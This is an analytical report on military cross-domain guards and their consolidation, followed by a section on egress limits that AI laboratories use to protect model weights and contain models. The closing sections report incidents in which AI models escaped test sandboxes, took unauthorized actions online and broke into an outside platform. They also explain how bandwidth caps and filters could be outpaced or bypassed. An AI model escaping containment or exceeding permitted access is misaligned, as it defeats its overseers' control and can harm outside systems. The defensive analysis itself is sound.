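It is still useful as an illustration of scale. A fleet of 1,480 vehicles with one guard each would have more copies than the 800 or so instances of Radiant Mercury that researchers reported in 2018. The Army's database would list the whole fleet as one record, but ten office guards as ten.

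### How many guards, and how many designs

The ten office guards could well cause more administrative trouble than the 1,480 in vehicles. Each office guard has its own approval and rules, so two of them might treat the same report differently. The vehicle guards are identical copies that share one authorization and one rule set, so they all block the same fields.

Each copy of a CDS needs physical upkeep, even when the copies are identical. Adam stresses that a CDS needs regular patches for as long as its weapon system is in use, and somebody has to install each patch in every vehicle, including those on operations. Adam suggests that building a CDS into hardware, such as a programmable chip, can greatly reduce these long-term costs for many weapon systems.

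The greater danger is that identical copies share every flaw. Suppose an army needs 1,480 guards and can use either one design or ten designs in equal numbers. Suppose also that each design independently has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that testers missed.

| | One design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed guards | 148 | 148 |
| Chance that at least one guard is flawed | 10% | 65% |
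| Chance that every guard is flawed | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

The average is the same, but the risks are very different. If all the guards lead into one Secret network, an attacker who can reach them needs only one flawed guard to get in. Using ten designs instead of one raises the attacker's chance of finding a way in from 10 percent to 65 percent.

A commander who worries about losing all the guards at once would prefer a variety of designs. If engineers find a serious flaw in the only design, the army may have to disconnect the whole fleet until they fix it. With ten designs, it would usually have to disconnect only 10 to 20 percent of the vehicles.

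The same budget also pays for ten times as much testing when there is only one design. But an enemy gains more from breaking that design. Capturing one vehicle gives them a copy to study, and whatever they learn applies to all the others. That is presumably one reason tactical guards need protection against tampering.

DoD does recommend variety in one situation, when data moves through several classification levels. In its 2015 instruction, it advises commands to consider different products at successive boundaries, such as one between unclassified and Secret networks and another between Secret and Top Secret, so that an attacker has to defeat both. With the invented figures, using the same product at both boundaries leaves a 10 percent chance that one flaw opens the whole path, while using two independent products leaves a 1 percent chance that both are flawed.

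Using different guards therefore improves security when they are placed one behind another, but weakens it when they are side by side. Most of the guards described so far are side by side, because many commands have attached their own to the same Secret network. For keeping intruders out of that network, many copies of a few well-tested guards are safer than the same number of different ones. The real difference is smaller than in the example, since guards from different makers may use the same operating system or commercial file scanner and so share some flaws.

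### Whether the halt worked

Neither Adam's briefing nor the Army's memorandums give the number of point solutions in use or of exemptions officials have granted, so the evidence on the halt's effect is indirect.

The push toward enterprise providers that Adam reports was still under way in February 2024, more than five years after the suspension, which implies that more than a few point solutions remained. The halt applied only to new guards and let existing ones keep running, so their survival does not mean that it failed.

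The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) describes the Army's cross-domain infrastructure as still "bifurcated and not standardized", which increases the risk to its network. The Army also says that existing processes weaken its ability to approve and deliver enterprise-level solutions quickly, and that it lacks capable services for critical missions. The halt depends on providers that can take over the work. Where they cannot, a unit fills in the questionnaire, waits for the answer and may then install its own guard anyway, so for some units the halt may only have caused a delay.

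The Army was using this description to justify giving one office control of its cloud-based solutions, so it had a reason to make the existing arrangements look bad, and it gave no figures. Still, its admission that the shared services were inadequate is more believable because the department generally prefers those services.

Sales figures do not show whether the halt reduced the number of point solutions. Orders for Radiant Mercury under the August 2019 contract came in faster than the original schedule implied, so demand for that guard did not collapse, but the orders may include upgrades, support and guards for enterprise providers. A fall in the number of point solutions would not prove that the halt caused it either, because one ISSE customer had already replaced 18 guards with three by 2016, before the halt.

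The best test of the halt would be the number of new point-to-point tickets in each year before and after October 2018, along with the exemptions that commands requested and the risk committee refused. DISA's database should contain most of this. Officials would also have to check whether tactical tickets rose as the others fell, which could mean that commands had relabeled their guards. New tickets would be a better measure than the total number of guards in operation. DISA marks a guard as operational until a support office reports otherwise, so the total may include guards switched off years ago.

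Tickets would also miss any guard that a command installed without permission, and DoD can act against such a guard only after somebody finds it. DoD requires officials who find one to notify the chain of command immediately so that it can decide whether to disconnect the device. US Strategic Command can order the removal of a CDS that endangers the department's networks.

The halt very likely prevented some new office guards, especially where a provider had offered to carry the data, because a program manager would need a strong reason to ask a general to sign a refusal. It probably had much less effect on guards already in place, and it was never meant to stop the spread of user workstations and vehicle guards.

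### The rules in 2026

DoD's 2015 instruction is still the basic policy, and the 2018 suspension and its 2019 guidance add the exemption procedure. DISA published version 6.1 of its connection guide in August 2023, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a new instruction in August 2026.

The Army has added its own restrictions. Under its 2024 policy, a unit that cannot use an enterprise provider and needs a point solution must seek an exemption through the Army's chief information security officer. The exemption can cover only a product on the national office's common list of approved products.

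The 2025 policy goes further for solutions that run in a commercial cloud, which Army organizations must get through the Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, the office that runs the Army's cloud. They can use another cloud solution only if they establish that the agency cannot meet the need and then get a waiver from the Army's chief information officer. An organization that goes elsewhere without a waiver can immediately lose its authorization to operate. The policy does not apply to tactical guards or to guards on an organization's own premises, which remain under the 2024 rules. The Army is thus also restricting the choice among shared services, presumably because separate cloud contracts could multiply like separate guards.

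The military can also reduce the need for guards by having fewer networks. It plans to merge about 17 networks that belong to its combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a specialty such as cyber warfare. If each of the 17 had one guard connecting it to SIPRNet, the merged network might need only one. Data could also move among the former networks without a guard, although the commands are unlikely to have connected more than a few pairs of them directly. The boundaries with networks outside the merger would remain. If allies shared the merged network, it would also need internal controls to keep one ally from reading what the United States had released only to another.

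## The 2022 order to inventory and upgrade every deployed CDS

On January 19, 2022, President Biden signed a memorandum requiring every agency, not just the Pentagon, to list the CDSs it was operating, check their patches and plan how to bring each one up to a stricter standard. The order covered the guards that the 2018 halt had left running. Officials had begun sorting through more than 800 supposed cross-domain products sixteen years earlier.

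### What agencies had to do

The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* applies to national security systems, which for this purpose include every system of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The director of the NSA oversees the security of these systems under the title of National Manager. Biden gave the director power to issue binding directives to the agencies that own them, and set these duties for CDSs:

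| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Within 60 days (March 20, 2022) | NSA director | Direct agencies to provide information on their CDSs, and set dates for it |
| Within 90 days (April 19, 2022) | Agency heads | Establish an inventory of all deployed CDSs, then maintain it |
| On the dates in the directive | Agencies | Check logs and patches, report on upgrades and submit plans |
| Whenever it happens | Agencies | Report a compromised network that hosts a CDS |

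The logs had to come from the systems connected to a CDS as well as from the CDS itself. A guard's log may show when a file crossed, but investigators may need the sending computer's log to learn which program sent it. For patches, agencies had to confirm only that each CDS had the latest *authorized* ones, so a guard could pass with a flaw whose fix was still awaiting approval.

Every installation also needed a plan for meeting the NSA's requirements, and the plan had to identify any funding barriers. The memorandum provided no money, so an agency could keep an old guard in place and still comply by reporting that it could not afford the upgrade. The NSA would at least learn which guards lacked funding for upgrades.

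Agencies already had to report break-ins on national security systems. The rule about networks that host a CDS mainly extends this requirement to the network at the other end of the CDS, such as a civilian agency's unclassified network that feeds data to a Secret one. An intruder there may not have reached anything classified, but may be able to send files to the guard.

Each agency kept its own inventory, classified up to Top Secret, and gave particular NSA staff access to it, so there was no single national list. The NSA decided what information each entry needed. Separate lists are harder to search, but a single list of every path into the government's classified networks would be very valuable to a spy.

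An agency head could exempt a system for unique mission needs, for example if the rules were impracticable for a military operation. The agency then had to tell the NSA what the system did, why the extra risk was acceptable and how a compromise would affect the mission. It also had to keep a consolidated inventory of its exceptions. One exception could cover a whole category of systems, so there could be far fewer exceptions than machines.

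### How much officials knew in 2022

The order is good evidence that the NSA lacked complete and current information about deployed CDSs, since it would have had little reason to demand the patch level, upgrade status and funding of every guard if it had already known them. Rob Joyce, the NSA's cybersecurity director, said in an agency announcement that the new powers would provide "necessary cybersecurity visibility". He was talking about national security systems in general, but the memorandum also describes CDSs as systems that "require centralized visibility".

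Before 2022, officials probably knew more about the Defense Department's guards than about those elsewhere. DISA had long kept a database of tickets for the department's guards and could have produced a rough list from it. Intelligence agencies approved their own guards, and civilian departments were outside the Pentagon's process. A ticket shows that the boards approved a guard but doesn't show whether its patches are current.

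According to the White House fact sheet *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum* (2022), adversaries "can seek to" use CDSs to reach classified networks, which describes a possible attack rather than a past one. The order does not prove that anyone had broken in through a CDS, that guards were unpatched or that agencies had no records. It also required agencies to inventory their national security systems and find any encryption that fell short of NSA standards.

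### Raise the Bar

The stricter standard is Raise the Bar, the NSA's program of requirements for designing, testing, installing and using CDSs. Published accounts give different starting dates. The Department of the Army dates a revised strategy to November 2017, Green Hills Software, a vendor, dates the first published standards to 2018, and Route Fifty's *Security compliance and collaboration* (2020) dates the unveiling to late 2018. These dates are compatible if the NSA settled its strategy in 2017 and issued detailed requirements the next year. The Army's word "revised" implies that there was an earlier version.

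According to Adam, the NSA updates the requirements every year to address new threats, technologies and vulnerabilities. The requirements apply to every CDS that the US government operates and to those it sells to foreign militaries. Version 4.1 is dated July 11, 2022, so agencies were planning their upgrades the same year the NSA changed the standard.

The full requirements are on restricted government websites, but vendors describe the main ideas. If a guard has only one filter for each kind of file and that filter misreads a malformed spreadsheet, nothing else may stop the file from reaching the classified network. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, a sales document, describes a newer method that uses two independent filters for each data type. An attacker then needs a file that gets past both, so the gain depends on the filters having different flaws.

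Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* lists related principles. Checks should be redundant, run on every item, and be impossible to bypass. A guard should also fail securely, so that a crashed filter blocks traffic instead of letting it through. The list also includes secure administration, regular maintenance and training, because a well-designed guard can still be badly run.

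Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* warns customers to expect these protections to affect cost, performance and operating procedures, and says that some vendors will leave the market. A site whose vendor leaves may have to buy another product, convert its rules and go through approval again. The Air Force Research Laboratory designed X-ARBITOR for Raise the Bar "from the ground-up", which suggests that some of the requirements are hard to add to an older guard.

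### Why every site has to do the work again

A vendor can build a new requirement into its product once, but each site then has to install the upgrade. This may require new hardware, and the site's administrators have to transfer the rule set and check that the new version still passes and blocks the right messages. A major upgrade also normally requires a new ticket, so the site has to go back to the approval boards.

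Suppose a product has five upgrade teams and each team needs two weeks per site. The teams can upgrade three shared guards in two weeks, 18 separate guards in eight weeks, and 483 in about three years and nine months. If the NSA revises the standard every year, it will have issued three more versions by the time the last site is upgraded to the first one. If officials let sites skip versions, many guards will be running to an old standard at any given time. A large shared guard takes longer to upgrade than a small one, so the real difference between shared and separate guards would be smaller.

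In *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection*, Boeing advertises a guard with hundreds of units deployed over more than 20 years, and says it has met the "ever-evolving" requirements at each step. The guards' owners presumably had to plan and test many of the resulting changes at their own sites.

The approved products may also be unsuitable for some sites. Bachicha (2022) observes in *Birds of a Feather*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation, that the national laboratories' problems differ from those of the usual CDS customer. An upgrade at a site like these could require development work.

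### The 2023 directive on internet-accessible networks

The Army's 2024 memorandum refers to Emergency Directive 2023-005, "Reducing Risk of Cross Domain Solutions for Internet Accessible Networks". The directive's text is on a restricted website, so the actions it required are not public.

The concern identified in the title is that people anywhere in the world can try to reach a guard if one of its networks is accessible from the internet.

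Under the 2022 memorandum, the NSA director may issue an emergency directive in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to national security systems, or to intelligence that an adversary intends to target them. The NSA must therefore have considered the danger serious. But a suspected vulnerability is enough to justify a directive, so this one is not evidence that anyone had broken in.

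A directive like this also tests an agency's inventory. An agency with a good inventory could quickly find the CDSs that face internet-accessible networks. Otherwise, it would have to ask every command and rely on each one to know the answer.

### How each guard adds to the attack surface

A network's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could try to get in or take data out. A guard adds to it by creating a path between two networks that might otherwise have no connection, and by running complicated software that has to read files from the less trusted side. A mistake in the parser, the code that interprets a file's structure, may let an attacker use a specially made file to crash the guard or take control of it. An attacker can look for such mistakes in the handling of each of the many file types that a guard like ISSE accepts.

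Attackers can also get in through administrators, who can change the rules. An attacker with a stolen administrator password may not need a software flaw. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office tests weapons and networks under realistic conditions, employs red teams. According to an analysis of four years of exercises in *Cybersecurity*, DOT&E's review of fiscal 2018, red teams preferred stolen credentials to software vulnerabilities.

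In the same review, DOT&E advised commands to shrink the attack surface of their most important systems, partly by eliminating connections not critical to the mission. It also described a red team whose break-in at one command allowed a second team, playing the same adversary, to attack another command. The two commands' networks trusted each other. DOT&E did not mention a guard in this case, but the result supports the view that a weak connection endangers other offices as well as the one that owns it.

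A single way in can be enough for an attacker. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 found that most commands it assessed had effective outer defenses, but that red teams generally succeeded once they got inside. Removing a guard reduces this danger only if its traffic stops or moves to a better-protected route.

### The chance that at least one guard is faulty

Suppose that each guard has a probability *p* of having a fault that an attacker could use, and that faults at different sites are independent. A given guard is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all *N* guards are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. It follows that:

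chance of at least one faulty guard = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1 percent, an invented figure, the chance is about 3 percent for three guards, 17 percent for 18 and 99 percent for 483. The ISSE customer had 18 guards before it consolidated and three afterward, and 483 Radiant Mercury systems were under support in 2009.

Better guards only partly offset the risk of having so many. Even with a *p* of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one fault among 483 guards is still 38 percent. To match the 3 percent chance for three ordinary guards, each of the 483 would have to be about 160 times less likely to be faulty than an ordinary one.

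The chance of a breach is lower than 99 percent, because an attacker also has to reach the faulty guard, find the fault and exploit it before somebody fixes it. If attackers manage this with one fault in ten, the chance of at least one breach across the 483 guards falls to 38 percent. The 483 systems do not all protect the same network, so a calculation for SIPRNet should count only the guards that lead there.

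### Faults that guards have in common

Faults in guards of the same make are unlikely to be independent, because the guards share any flaw in the product. Other faults are local, such as a missed patch, a badly written rule or a weak password. In the table, each guard's chance of being faulty stays at about 1 percent, but the portion of that chance that comes from shared flaws varies.

| Guards | All faults local | Half local, half shared | All faults shared |
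|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 18 | 17% | 9% | 1% |
| 483 | 99% | 91% | 1% |

In the last column, extra guards do not raise the chance of a fault, but any fault affects all of them at once. The middle column is more realistic, though the even split is arbitrary. Even if local faults make up only half of each guard's risk, they dominate once there are hundreds of guards.

After a vendor releases a patch for a shared flaw, the flaw remains only at sites that have not installed the patch. The more sites there are, the longer the slowest one is likely to take. Given Bailey's complaint in 2008 that many customers neglected their guards, this delay may be one of the more important ways in which having more CDSs increases the risk. It also explains why the White House wanted agencies to check the patches on every CDS, not just the version of each product.

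### Fewer guards with more traffic

Consolidation reduces the number of guards without reducing the traffic, so a failure of a shared guard exposes more data. If 18 guards carry equal shares of an organization's traffic and three shared guards replace them, the comparison at a *p* of 1 percent is:

| | 18 separate guards | 3 shared guards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 17% | 3% |
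| Share of traffic through each guard | 6% | 33% |
| Average share of traffic through faulty guards | 1% | 1% |

If the harm comes from leaked data and grows in proportion to the traffic, consolidation doesn't change the average harm. The organization has fewer leaks, but each one is six times as large. A large leak could do more than six times the damage, because an adversary can combine several organizations' data.

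If the harm comes from an intruder entering the Secret network, one faulty guard is enough to allow it, so three shared guards are much safer than 18 separate ones. The organization would lose that advantage only if each shared guard were almost six times as likely to be faulty as each separate one.

Consolidation does little to prevent mistakes in the rules, because the organization still has the same data flows. If each of 18 channels independently has a 1 percent chance of having a rule that releases too much, the chance of at least one mistake is 17 percent, whether the channels are on 18 machines or three.

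The value of *p* may also change. An enterprise provider's full-time staff should lower it, but a guard that carries six times as much data is worth more effort to an attacker. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* describes a similar tradeoff in cloud computing and related technologies, which make data sharing more efficient but concentrate the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. It also notes that links between systems and networks magnify the risk from local weaknesses, which is a reason to have fewer separate connections. Neither point is specifically about guards.

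The case for fewer guards is strong when the main worry is intrusion and the provider is competent, but much weaker when the main worry is a leak through one very busy guard.

### Tests, inspections and the lack of a public case

Official testers have examined CDSs for years but have published few results. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E was still researching techniques and tools for testing them. It sponsored a classified assessment the next year. In fiscal 2023 it reviewed how the department was using CDSs and concluded that their ability to withstand cyberattacks needed further evaluation.

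DOT&E then put CDSs on its oversight list to ensure rigorous testing and "full awareness of the operational state" of their capabilities. The inventories had been due in April 2022, so this wording suggests that the test office, at least, still lacked that awareness. The agencies may have met the deadline anyway, because an inventory can be complete without showing how well the equipment works under attack.

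The Defense Department's network inspection program also covers CDSs, according to slides from a 2024 event of AFCEA, a military communications association. The slides list them alongside network boundaries and vulnerability scans.

None of these public documents attributes a breach to a CDS or shows that the number of guards caused one. This is only weak evidence that guards are safe, because many of the detailed results are classified and an agency would have good reason to keep a successful attack secret. Without a publicly documented failure, though, the argument about the number of guards rests on how guards work and on general findings about military networks.

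### Inventories and upgrades in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published count of the CDSs that agencies found, or of those that now meet Raise the Bar. Public information on progress mostly covers individual systems and policies.

Under the Army's 2024 policy, one office keeps the records of CDSs on unclassified, Secret and coalition networks, and another keeps the records for intelligence and Top Secret networks, so finding the Army's full total requires combining the two. If a CDS on the first group of networks departs from its approved security settings, the department's boards decide whether the unit may keep using it, so it does not automatically go out of service.

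Shared services may make upgrades easier, because a provider that runs one service for many customers can upgrade it once for all of them, although it still has to check each customer's flows. The Department of the Army's 2025 cloud policy requires users of the Army's shared cloud CDS to meet Raise the Bar. The shared CDS that Mohseni describes received authorization in June 2025.

Testing has continued for some systems. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* lists assessments of CDSs for the Joint Fires Network, a system that helps commanders coordinate long-range attacks. Results from experiments with the network then helped a CDS gain approval, according to the 2025 report. The same report recommended more government-led cyber testing for the Space Force's command-and-control software, including testing of cross-domain solutions.

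DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, has less capacity for this work than it had in 2023. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports on a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. DOT&E had 173 programs on its oversight list in May 2025 and removed 90 after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to the office. Some of the 90 had ended or merged with other programs. It is unclear whether CDSs are still on the list. If DOT&E removed them, the Pentagon lost one of its few independent checks on how well deployed guards resist attack.

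## Limits on outbound traffic at AI laboratories and the exceptions to them

AI laboratories also limit outbound traffic, or egress, from their most sensitive networks, mainly to protect the model weights held there. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model and could run it without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. The developer would have no way to recall the stolen copy. Much ordinary work still needs an outside connection, so laboratories also grant egress exceptions, which exempt a particular system, team or destination from the general limit.

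### Why a slow connection protects a large file

A password or a short Secret message can leave a network in a fraction of a second over almost any connection. An AI model's weights are far bigger. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. The time needed to copy it out is its size divided by the speed of the connection.

| Cap on outbound traffic | Full file (2 terabytes) | Rounded copy (0.5 terabytes) |
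|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The right-hand column assumes that the thief first rounds each weight to half a byte. The rounded model performs somewhat worse but still works, and the thief can send it out in a quarter of the time. Both columns also assume a single exit. Using several capped exits would be faster because their allowances add up.

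A cap only slows a theft, so its value depends on how quickly somebody notices. If a laboratory needs three days to detect and stop a theft, it has to keep the cap below about 15 megabits per second to protect even the rounded copy.

One advantage of a cap on outbound traffic over the content filters in a military guard is that it works even if nobody recognizes the stolen file. A thief may well get the weights past a filter by encrypting them or splitting them into pieces that look like ordinary data, but the total volume stays the same.

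For the same reason, a cap does little to protect small secrets, such as a note describing a new training method. It also does little to contain an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, because an agent can send commands to an outside computer in a few kilobytes. To contain an agent, a laboratory has to control which destinations the agent can reach.

### How a request gets out

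If a laboratory blocks all outbound traffic by default, a researcher's training job cannot download a software package from a public registry until somebody adds that registry to a list of allowed destinations.

The laboratory will probably not let the job connect to the registry directly, but it can send the request through a proxy, an intermediate server that checks the request, opens its own connection to the registry and logs what passes. A proxy works much like a cross-domain guard, though it usually inspects the content less closely. Public registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so a rule that specifies only the registry's address also lets data out. The proxy has to allow downloads and block uploads. A bandwidth cap on the same path limits how fast data can leave if the rule is wrong.

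The laboratory could instead keep its own copy of the package registry on an internal server. Training jobs would then need no outside connection, and only the server that updates the copy would need an exception. But someone has to keep the copy current, and a researcher who needs a package released that morning may still ask for a direct connection.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also requires a second person to approve access to model weights at the time of each request. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the employee must log in with a physical security key and justify the request, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who steals one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

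This rule governs only access to the weights, but a laboratory could approve exceptions to its limits on outbound traffic in the same way. OpenAI may already have done so indirectly. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, a summary of an older company post, describes approval by several people for access to sensitive resources and for changes to the code that OpenAI deploys. The company also defined its infrastructure in code, and if that code included the network rules, a new outbound connection would have needed a second reviewer too.

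### Ordinary work that needs a connection

Most of the obvious requests for exceptions come from six common needs. The last column lists ways to narrow each exception. Only some of these appear in laboratories' published accounts.

| Need | What leaves | A narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Software packages | Requests to public registries | An internal copy of the registry |
| Monitoring data | A constant stream of logs and measurements | An internal collector that forwards only selected fields |
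| Checkpoint transfers | Complete copies of the weights | A private link that opens for a limited time |
| Outside evaluators | The model's answers, and sometimes live internet traffic | Access to the model alone, or work on the laboratory's premises |
| Cloud partners | Copies of the weights for the partner to host | Equivalent controls at the partner |
| Customer deployments | The model's answers | Separate machines, each with its own cap |

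Checkpoint transfers are the most awkward exception. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, and a laboratory may have to move it to another data center. A bandwidth cap low enough to prevent theft would also prevent this transfer, so the laboratory has to raise the cap on that route or build a separate route. The volume of data then no longer distinguishes a legitimate transfer from a theft, and the laboratory has to rely on the destination, the time and the person who approved the transfer.

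Customer traffic poses a different problem because many small answers add up to a large total. A service that sends a billion answers a day, at five kilobytes each, sends five terabytes, or two and a half times the full file in the example. A company-wide cap that allowed this traffic would be too high to stop a thief. But if a thousand machines share the work, each normally sends only about five gigabytes a day. At that rate, one machine would need 400 days to leak the full file, so a cap on each machine can still protect the weights.

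When cloud partners host its models, a laboratory also depends on outbound connections it does not control. Anthropic requires these partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including approval by several people, separation from other systems, audit logs and penetration tests. Each partner still has its own engineers, software suppliers and, presumably, exceptions to its limits on outbound traffic.

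Evaluators often test a model's ability to attack computers, which makes an unintended outside connection more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to run these tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that connects only to the interface through which software sends requests to the model. It also asks them to keep the passwords for that interface outside the sandbox.

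For tests that need the real internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. One test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows why this matters. The institute had given a Claude model internet access, and in August 2026 it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorized actions online. A check for accidental openings would not have flagged the connection, because it was intentional.

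A laboratory can also bring the evaluators on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with four outside organizations and includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols. This should reduce the need to send sensitive material out, although the evaluators still have to take their findings out of the laboratory.

### What the laboratories have published

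*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, gave the field a common scale of five security levels. The highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. The recommended levels are targets, and outsiders cannot tell from them which connections Google allows.

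Anthropic gave a more specific account in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that its policy requires once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections but applied them as a precaution.

Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere, but regards its limits on outbound bandwidth as more unusual and experimental. It called the first version "preliminary" and expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would struggle to get the model weights out before being noticed. The limits were meant to work even against an attacker who had already compromised much of the company's systems. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. It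 did not publish the limits or the number of network exits they covered.

Anthropic found that having to work out how data was leaving its internal systems also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This is plausible, because setting a sensible cap on a path requires knowing what normally uses it. It also suggests that Anthropic's earlier knowledge of those flows was incomplete.

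ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and some broad state-sponsored attacks. It does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, so it falls well short of RAND's highest level. It also excludes insiders who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not cover some of the people best placed to misuse an exception, although the approval rule still applies to them.

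Anthropic also acknowledged exceptions to its security controls. Its list of continuing work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and making it easier to see whether staff resolved them on time. This refers to controls in general, so it does not prove that there were exceptions to the bandwidth limits. But the company was treating exceptions as something to track and reduce, which the Pentagon did with its point solutions only after they had spread.

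By August 2026 Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Each legitimate connection therefore needs an exception, but Anthropic has not said how many it granted. The block was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April. Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, retired some shared internal services, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

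OpenAI listed egress controls among its defenses in December 2025 but gave little detail. It announced larger changes after July 2026, when its models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in a forthcoming model as reasons to strengthen containment.

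Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was separating riskier work from the internet and trying to keep an attacker who compromised one job or supporting service from automatically gaining wider access. OpenAI had also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced permanent privileges.

Both companies thus removed some shared services, whereas the Pentagon was trying to move its commands onto shared ones. These policies are less opposed than they seem, because an internal service that many jobs can reach may give an attacker a path between those jobs, while a shared military guard is supposed to keep its users' data flows apart. But a laboratory that sends all its exceptions through one proxy has to secure that proxy very well.

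### Test environments connected to the internet by mistake

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open in each case, so they could reach the internet without breaking through a boundary.

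Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, Irregular, neither of which knew the connection was open. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In August it added that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

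The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic began looking for such cases only on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of runs that also had access, one of which contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

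The review was thorough, but it suggests that Anthropic had no reliable record of which test environments were connected. The company had to infer this from what the models did. A model that had access but never used it might leave no trace in a transcript, so the scan could more easily establish what harm had occurred than how many environments had been connected.

The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, so the failure was in containing the models, not in the network that protects the weights. There is also no sign that the open connections began as approved exceptions, so even a complete list of those exceptions would have omitted them. Someone has to test the boundary from the inside to find connections that nobody knows about.

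Under Anthropic's new practices, evaluators should verify the configuration before every evaluation and have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also built an automatic monitor for its internal tests. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access or tries to escape, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

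In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it gave more weight to the models' conduct, but it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### A gap in OpenAI's DNS filtering

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the pause and the safeguards that followed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) identifies the fault in the boundary as a gap in DNS filtering.

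The domain name system (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Most networked programs depend on it, so an environment that blocks other traffic may still allow DNS lookups. Filters then have to restrict which lookups go through and where they go. A gap in those filters can leave a path to the outside even if the environment's other rules are correct.

The fault came to light about a month after OpenAI announced its tighter network controls. The company was still introducing them, so the fault does not mean they were useless. But it shows how hard it is to seal a network one path at a time, especially when the path belongs to a basic service that engineers may not think of as an exit. Nothing in OpenAI's public account suggests that the gap came from an approved exception or a buildup of them.

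When training resumed, OpenAI removed the live internet connection. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that models in training now use a stored version of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, covers both training and evaluation and describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new boundaries.

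A stored copy of the web removes the most open-ended reason for an exception, because a model that browses live pages needs access to a huge and changing set of destinations. The offline environment still needs a controlled way to bring in fresh pages and software and to take out results, but engineers can specify these transfers in advance. However, stored pages go out of date and may not behave as live websites would.

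OpenAI also prepared for the boundary to fail again. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, describes monitoring that automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Copying weights over a capped connection would take much longer, but an agent could send many commands in 35 seconds, and that period begins only when somebody gives the order.

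The ban on live connections applies to the research stage. OpenAI has separate safeguards for models its staff use and for models it releases to customers, who often want them to search the web. The company has concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It now monitors every internal use that involves tools.

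### What is not public

No laboratory appears to have published how many egress exceptions it has, who owns them or how they expire. Anthropic's approvals for access to weights expire automatically, but the company has not said whether permissions to send data out of its clusters do too. The size of the caps and the lists of allowed destinations are also secret.

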